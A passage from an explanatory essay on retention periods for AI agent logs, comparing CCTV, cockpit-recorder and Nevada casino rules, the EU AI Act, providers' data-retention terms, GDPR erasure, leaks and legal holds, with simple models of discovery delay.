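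Real delays may not fit this curve. Suppose nine in ten problems come to light after three days on average, and the rest after 273 days on average. The overall average is still 30 days, but keeping records for 31 days preserves 91% of those needed, and keeping them for 180 days preserves only 95%. The extra five months add little because nearly all the records still lost after the first month involve slow problems, many of which take more than six months to come to light.

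A company also can't rely on its past investigations to estimate the average delay before a problem is discovered. If it deletes logs after 31 days, any problem that only a log could reveal must be found within 31 days or not at all, so the investigations leave out the problems that would have taken longer to find.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board knew within seconds. But the cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time after the landing, so it overwrote the whole flight before investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could retrieve the recording.

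The delay in the formula therefore has to include the time it takes somebody to protect the record, even if people notice the problem immediately. A US law passed in May 2024 requires 25-hour recorders on new airliners, and on existing ones by 2030. With 25 hours of recording, somebody who doesn't remember the recorder until the next morning can still save the record.

The same investigation lost a second recording after a much longer delay. Workers at Boeing's factory removed the panel in September 2023, and somebody put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. Boeing could not find any paperwork for the job. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators in March 2024 that investigators had asked for the factory's security footage and learned that it no longer existed. Boeing said it normally kept video for 30 days.

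About 108 days passed between the work and the accident, so the footage would have been gone even if investigators had asked for it the day it happened. Keeping footage for six months would have preserved it. Nobody at the factory had reason to lock the recording in September, because reinstalling a panel is routine work.

### CCTV minimums in the UK

UK police have traditionally recommended keeping CCTV footage for 31 days. Cohen and colleagues explain that the police may want to see footage of the days before a major incident as well as the incident itself. A town-centre system should therefore keep everything for the full period.

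This adds to the time a recorder has to cover. If investigators need *w* days of footage from before the event, the share of cases in which they can get all of it is:

1 − e^(−(*R* − *w*) ÷ *m*)

Suppose the average delay is three days and the police want footage from the two weeks before the incident. A 31-day recorder still has all of it in 99.7% of cases, but a 14-day recorder never does, because it starts losing the oldest of that footage on the day of the incident.

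For small premises, Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping video for at least 14 days. They reason that incidents there are usually less serious or isolated, that two weeks gives the authorities time to collect the video, and that data protection advice is not to keep it longer than necessary. If the delay is three days and the lead-up isn't needed, 14 days preserves 99% of the needed footage, so it is sensible for a shop whose owner will soon notice a broken window, but too short for theft by staff that only a yearly stock count reveals.

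More recent guidance has not settled on a longer period. *Police requirements for CCTV systems* usually recommends 31 days, but notes that keeping video longer may sometimes be useful, provided this doesn't reduce the quality of recent recordings. *Retention of CCTV Footage*, a UK government document, advises against keeping footage for more than 30 days unless there is a reason, such as a police request, an active investigation or a lawsuit. It also advises owners to record each deletion, which would let an investigator tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious gap.

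Lawmakers can require longer retention where they expect checks to be slower. Welsh regulations from 2024 on cameras in slaughterhouses require CCTV images and information to be kept for 90 days.

### Nevada's 2026 casino rules

Casinos are an unusually good test of recording modes because a regulator specifies the mode for each camera. Nevada's rules changed on 3 April 2026. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Surveillance Standards for Nonrestricted and Restricted Licensees* (2026) defines a dedicated camera as one required to record a specific activity continuously. Before the change, a casino could use time-lapse recording instead with advance approval from the Board's chair, and it could use motion-activated cameras in two places.

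The marked-up draft of the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to the Surveillance Standards for Nonrestricted Licensees* (2026) shows that the Board deleted references to two places: the part of the cashiers' cage or vault where staff process fills and credits (movements of chips to and from the gaming tables), and the rack for drop boxes (the locked boxes that collect cash from the tables).

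| Subject | Before | From 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cameras | Continuous, or time-lapse with approval | Continuous |
| Area for fills and credits | Dedicated or motion-activated camera | Dedicated camera |
| Drop-box rack | Dedicated or motion-activated camera | No separate rule, but the system must be able to record all drop boxes in the count room |
| Keno and bingo draws | Dedicated or automatically activated camera | No change |
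| General retention | 7 days for dedicated and motion-activated cameras, 3 days for other recordings | 7 days for all required coverage, rising to 15 on 3 April 2027 |

The exception for keno and bingo covers the device that draws the balls or numbers. A casino may still use a camera that starts automatically, as long as it records the draw clearly enough to identify the result. The revision did not change this wording.

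Some recordings have longer minimum periods. Casinos must keep footage for 30 days if it shows security staff detaining or questioning someone. In gaming salons, private rooms for wealthy gamblers, cameras must record continuously and the casino must keep the video for 45 days. The minimum for nightclubs on casino premises rose from seven days to 15, without the extra year to prepare. Nightclubs must keep footage for 30 days if it shows a detention, a formal security interview or medical treatment.

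The revision did not impose continuous recording everywhere. For ordinary table games, the rules require a system that can monitor and record the table, but they do not specify a dedicated camera for each one. The Board also relaxed the requirement for dedicated cameras on slot machines, raising the payout threshold from $250,000 to $500,000.

### The Board's reasons

The Nevada Gaming Control Board has published only general reasons for the recording changes. Its *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 5.160* (2025) gave the aim as "to align recording standards with technological advancements". A February notice (Nevada Gaming Control Board, 2026) used similar words and said the Board had redrafted the rules after hearing from the industry. In June, its *Nevada Gaming Regulators Complete Modernization Initiative* (2026) listed surveillance among the updates that help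 the Board monitor and oversee gambling.

None of these statements explains why motion activation is no longer allowed, why draws kept their exception or why the Board chose 15 days. The change therefore shows that one experienced regulator no longer accepts a motion trigger where staff move chips in and out of the cage, but not that motion-activated cameras had missed anything.

Okerberg (2025) wrote *Joint Comments to Proposed Amendments to NGC Regulation 5.160* for two companies that manage gambling at about 1,044 small locations in Nevada, most of which probably had no system that would comply. She objected to the cost of new equipment and the lack of space for monitors, but did not challenge the retention period or the loss of motion activation. The February draft included her suggestion that a slot-machine operator could name one of its own staff to provide access to footage. It gave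 existing locations until April 2027 to comply, rather than exempting them until they changed hands, closed for six months or were remodelled, as she had proposed.

Keeping footage for 15 days instead of seven slightly more than doubles the disk space needed. Eight cameras with the custody suite's settings would need 2,488 GB instead of 1,161 GB. The benefit depends on how quickly casinos detect a problem. Larger casinos must staff their surveillance rooms almost constantly, so the delay could be short. If it averages three days, the longer period raises the share of footage preserved from 90% to 99%. For frauds that take an average of 90 days to discover, the share rises from 7% to 15%.

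The Board requires each casino to log every malfunction and repair of its surveillance system and to keep that log for at least a year after the last entry, much longer than it must keep the video. An auditor could then find out that a camera failed on a particular night long after the casino had deleted that night's footage from the other cameras.

### The federal tribal standard

Federal rules for bingo and certain card games at casinos on tribal land still allow motion-activated cameras. The eCFR's *Minimum Internal Control Standards for Class II Gaming* (2012), in a version current to August 2026, allows either a dedicated camera or a motion-activated one in the area of a cage or vault where staff exchange and transfer funds. Tribal regulators may set stricter rules.

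The federal exception is almost the reverse of Nevada's. The federal standard, as published on FindLaw, requires a dedicated camera for a manual bingo draw but allows a motion-activated one in the cage, while Nevada requires the dedicated camera in the cage and allows an automatic one for the draw. Because the two regulators allow triggered recording in different places, even though the rooms are nearly the same, developers of agents have no obvious general rule to copy.

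The federal minimum for keeping casino footage is seven days. If a casino discovers a suspected crime, suspicious activity or a detention "within the initial retention period", it must copy the footage and keep it for at least a year. This works well for problems discovered quickly, but a theft discovered on day eight falls outside the rule, and the footage may already be gone. If discovery took 30 days on average, only 21% of cases would be found in time for their footage to be kept for the year.

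A separate federal standard for Class III gaming, which includes slot machines and blackjack, is no longer enforceable. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *Minimum Internal Control Standards* (2018) suspended it because a court ruled in 2006 that the Commission lacked the authority to issue it. The Commission now offers non-binding guidance, although many agreements between tribes and states still refer to the old standard. CustomsMobile's *What does this part cover?* (2018) still showed the standard as suspended when checked in February 2026. The suspended text, which FindLaw reproduces, allowed motion-activated cameras in the same two places as Nevada's old rules.

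### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets logging rules for what it calls high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, policing and other areas where an error could seriously harm somebody. The food warehouse's database agent would probably not be one of them, so these rules would not require the company to keep any log of the agent's work.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

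- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially
- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation

Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

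Under the Act's original text, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

In the simple model, keeping logs for six months preserves nearly all needed records if the average delay is 30 days and about 86% if it is 90. Six months would not have been enough for the fourth incident that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity evaluations. That incident dated from January and came to light in August, more than six months later, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the record.

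The articles let the provider decide most of what a log contains. They do not mention tool calls, their arguments or results, or reasoning traces. One provider might log the full text of every step and another only the time and type of each, and both could argue that they had recorded the relevant events. The second log would not show which tables the warehouse agent had deleted.

The phrase about control leaves another gap. A deployer may have the agent program's log while the model's provider has the full reasoning trace. If the deployer requested a contract under which the provider retains nothing, it is unclear how much the deployer must do to preserve its own copy.

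Article 12 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. This minimum combines two CCTV recording modes, because every use leaves a brief record and a match triggers keeping the image.

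The minimum log also has a motion trigger's usual weakness. If the software fails to recognise a wanted person, the log will show that the system was running but won't include the person's picture. An auditor could use the log to examine false matches but not to measure how many wanted people the software missed.

### What model providers keep

Companies that sell access to models generally keep ordinary prompts and responses for several weeks. Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI kept the logs it used to detect abuse of its API for up to 30 days unless the law required longer. Anthropic normally deleted its API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, and Google kept those from its Gemini API for 55 days to monitor abuse. Providers revise these terms often, so an organisation should save the version in force when its agent runs.

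Anthropic's terms let it keep flagged content much longer. If its systems flagged a conversation as breaking the usage policy, the company could keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

In practice, this is motion-triggered recording with a long buffer. The provider stores everything for a month, keeps what a classifier marks as important, and deletes the rest. Cisco Meraki's older cameras work much like this, but with a buffer of three days. With a month-long buffer, a customer who complains in the second week can still obtain a record that the classifier didn't mark, whereas a camera that records only on motion has no footage of anything it failed to detect.

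The effect can be estimated with the same model. Let *r* be the classifier's recall, with flagged records kept for 730 days and the others for 30. If the average delay is 90 days, the share of needed records preserved is:

*r* × (1 − e^(−730 ÷ 90)) + (1 − *r*) × (1 − e^(−30 ÷ 90))

If the classifier's recall is 80%, this comes to 86%, about the same as keeping everything for 180 days. For a kind of problem the classifier never flags, the figure is 28%.

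Agent mistakes will probably fall in the second group, because providers built these classifiers to find people misusing a model, for example to write malware. The warehouse employee asked for a routine cleanup, and neither the request nor the agent's response broke a usage policy. The provider would therefore delete its copy on the ordinary schedule, and the warehouse would depend on its own log.

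A zero-retention contract, like the OpenAI arrangement described earlier, removes even the buffer. Such contracts can have exceptions. OpenAI's terms in 2025 allowed it to keep images that its scanner flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, so a trigger could still save a record when all other recording was off.

The customer's own copy can also expire without anyone choosing to delete it. In 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted local session transcripts after 30 days by default. A developer with a zero-retention contract who never changed that setting would then have had no transcript of the session, either locally or from the provider.

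### Data protection

Storing text costs too little to explain such short retention periods. The more serious limits come from the people and companies whose information is in the logs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It doesn't set a number of days, so a company that keeps agent logs for a year has to be able to explain why six months would not be enough. Measurements of how long it takes to discover problems would justify the longer period much better than saying the logs might be needed.

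Agent logs often contain data about people who have never used the agent. If a hospital's agent reads a patient's file to book an appointment, the log will include part of that file in the tool result. The patient may then ask the hospital to erase it. The GDPR allows the hospital to refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim, but not just because it prefers to keep complete logs.

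Erasure is awkward for a tamper-evident log. In the hash chain described earlier, each fingerprint depends on the text of its entry, so deleting the text makes that part of the chain impossible to check. Developers can avoid this by putting only a fingerprint of the entry into the chain:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, H(*e*ₙ, *s*ₙ))

Here, *s*ₙ is a random number that the logger stores beside entry *e*ₙ. To erase the entry, the company deletes both and keeps the inner fingerprint, H(*e*ₙ, *s*ₙ). An auditor can still check that nobody has removed or reordered any entries, although the text is gone. Short entries are easy to guess, so without the random number, someone could calculate the fingerprint of every patient's name and see which one matched.

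### Confidential logs and stolen logs

A log can be as sensitive as anything the agent has read. A coding agent might print a file of passwords, and a law firm's agent might copy advice to clients into its tool results. The firm may have promised its clients to keep that advice in one place, but a complete log creates a second copy, often in a system that more people can open.

Attackers have good reason to look for these copies. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without a password. The database contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

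The retention period determines how much one such mistake can expose. A company with 1,000 runs a day stores 31,000 runs if it keeps them for 31 days, and 180,000 if it keeps them for 180. With an average delay of 30 days, the longer period raises the share of needed records preserved from 64% to 99.8%. Doubling it to 360 days would double the number of runs a mistake could expose but preserve almost no more of the needed records.

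### When a record stops being worth its risk

These two effects can be combined to estimate when to delete a record. Each further day of storage costs a fixed amount, *c*, for disk space and the risk of a leak. The chance that somebody will need the record on that day falls as it gets older. If *p* is the chance that anybody ever needs it and *L* is the loss from not having it, the expected benefit of keeping it on day *t* is:

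(*p* × *L* ÷ *m*) × e^(−*t* ÷ *m*)

The company should delete the record when this falls to *c*, which happens at:

*t* = *m* × ln(*p* × *L* ÷ (*m* × *c*))

In the earlier example, the chance that an auditor would need a given run was one in two million, and not having it would cost $1 million, so *p* × *L* is $0.50. Storage and exposure together cost about 1.1 cents a year. In the example with medical details, exposure alone cost $1 a year.

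| | Average delay of 30 days | Average delay of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Delete after 189 days | Delete after 469 days |
| Run with medical details | Delete after 54 days | Delete after 64 days |

For ordinary runs, how long to keep records depends heavily on how quickly problems are discovered, and six months is about right if that takes a month on average. For medical runs, the harm from exposing the records matters more. A hospital in this example should delete the text after about two months, even though with a 90-day discovery delay it would lose half of the records it later needed.

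The leak figures are invented, so the retention periods are only illustrations. The formula also assumes one retention period for the whole record. The hospital could do better by deleting the patient's details after two months and keeping the rest.

### Disclosure in court

Any record a company keeps can become evidence in a lawsuit. In December 2023, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. OpenAI normally erased chats within about 30 days of a user deleting them. The publishers argued that erasing them could destroy evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

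On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero-retention contracts, because those contracts left no logs to preserve.

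The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and the court approved this in October 2025. OpenAI could resume its normal deletion schedule for chats from 26 September onwards, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

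For more than four months, deleting a chat did not really remove it. A retention policy only covers normal circumstances, so a company should avoid promising users that deletion is certain.

The case also gives companies a reason to record less, since a court cannot order disclosure of a log that never existed. Recording less is an advantage for a company with nothing to prove, but it is much less attractive to one that needs the log to defend itself by showing that its agent followed instructions.

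### Legal hold

An order like Wang's is one form of legal hold, a duty to preserve records for a dispute or investigation even if they are scheduled for deletion. The duty can begin before any order. In US federal courts, an organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If it destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the organisation.

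CCTV owners apply a hold by locking or exporting a sequence. To hold an agent's log, the company has to suspend automatic deletion in every system that stores part of the run, including the agent program, the database and any outside provider. It should also preserve the model's version and the instructions in force at the time. When the dispute ends, somebody has to release the hold, or the records will stay indefinitely.

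A narrow hold is better for privacy. The warehouse could preserve every run that used the deleted table in the previous month and let the rest expire. The order against OpenAI was broad partly because the publishers could not identify the relevant chats in advance. A searchable index of runs would make narrower requests possible.

A legal hold cannot recover records that have already been deleted. If the food safety manager reports the missing readings on day 40 and the company keeps logs for 31 days, its lawyers can preserve only what remains. Legal holds reduce the need to keep everything for years, but only if the ordinary retention period is longer than the time it takes to discover most problems.

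### Complete logs or minimum evidence

Some engineers and investigators favour complete logs because nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. In the warehouse run, the crucial evidence was a timestamp in a list of tables, and no sensible selection of important fields would have included it. If a log omits such a detail, later analysis cannot restore it, and a rerun may not reproduce it.

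The opposing view is that an organisation should keep only the evidence it needs to answer foreseeable questions, and let very few people read it. Every extra field is something an employee could misuse or a thief could publish. Shi and DiFranzo argued against full logs on privacy grounds, as did the OpenTelemetry project. People may also behave differently if they know an agent keeps everything they type.

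Encryption addresses part of this objection. It protects the logs on a stolen disk unless the thief also gets the key, and it lets a company erase every copy of a run at once by destroying that run's key. But it doesn't stop someone authorised to read the logs from misusing them, and a court can order a company to decrypt them.

Role-based access limits who can read what, for example by showing engineers only the metadata and letting auditors open the text. Nevada casinos do something similar by limiting access to the surveillance room to surveillance staff, key employees and others named in the casino's plan. They must also tell the Nevada Gaming Control Board about any remote access before using it. UK police guidance asks CCTV owners to record who has used the system and when. For agents, the people who open runs should not be able to edit the log of who opened which run.

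Cockpit voice recorders combine very complete recording with very limited access. They pick up everything the pilots say, including private conversation, but US law forbids the NTSB from releasing the sound to the public. Investigators can listen to all of it and publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Pilots' unions had long objected to longer recordings on privacy grounds, and Congress kept the ban on releasing the sound when it extended the recordings from two hours to 25.

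Even a well-guarded archive may leak, and keeping content for a shorter time than metadata limits what a leak would expose. The food warehouse might keep the full text of each run for 180 days, encrypted and open only to two auditors, and keep the thin record described earlier for three years. If the average delay is 90 days, 14% of investigations would begin after the text was deleted. The auditors could still identify the run in those cases, but they would have little evidence of why it went wrong.

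Metadata can also be sensitive. A record showing that a hospital's agent opened a particular patient's file at a cancer clinic reveals a great deal, even without any of the file's text. The hospital could replace the patient's name with a code and store the key to the codes separately, but it would have to keep that key for as long as it wanted to be able to tell the patient who had read the file.
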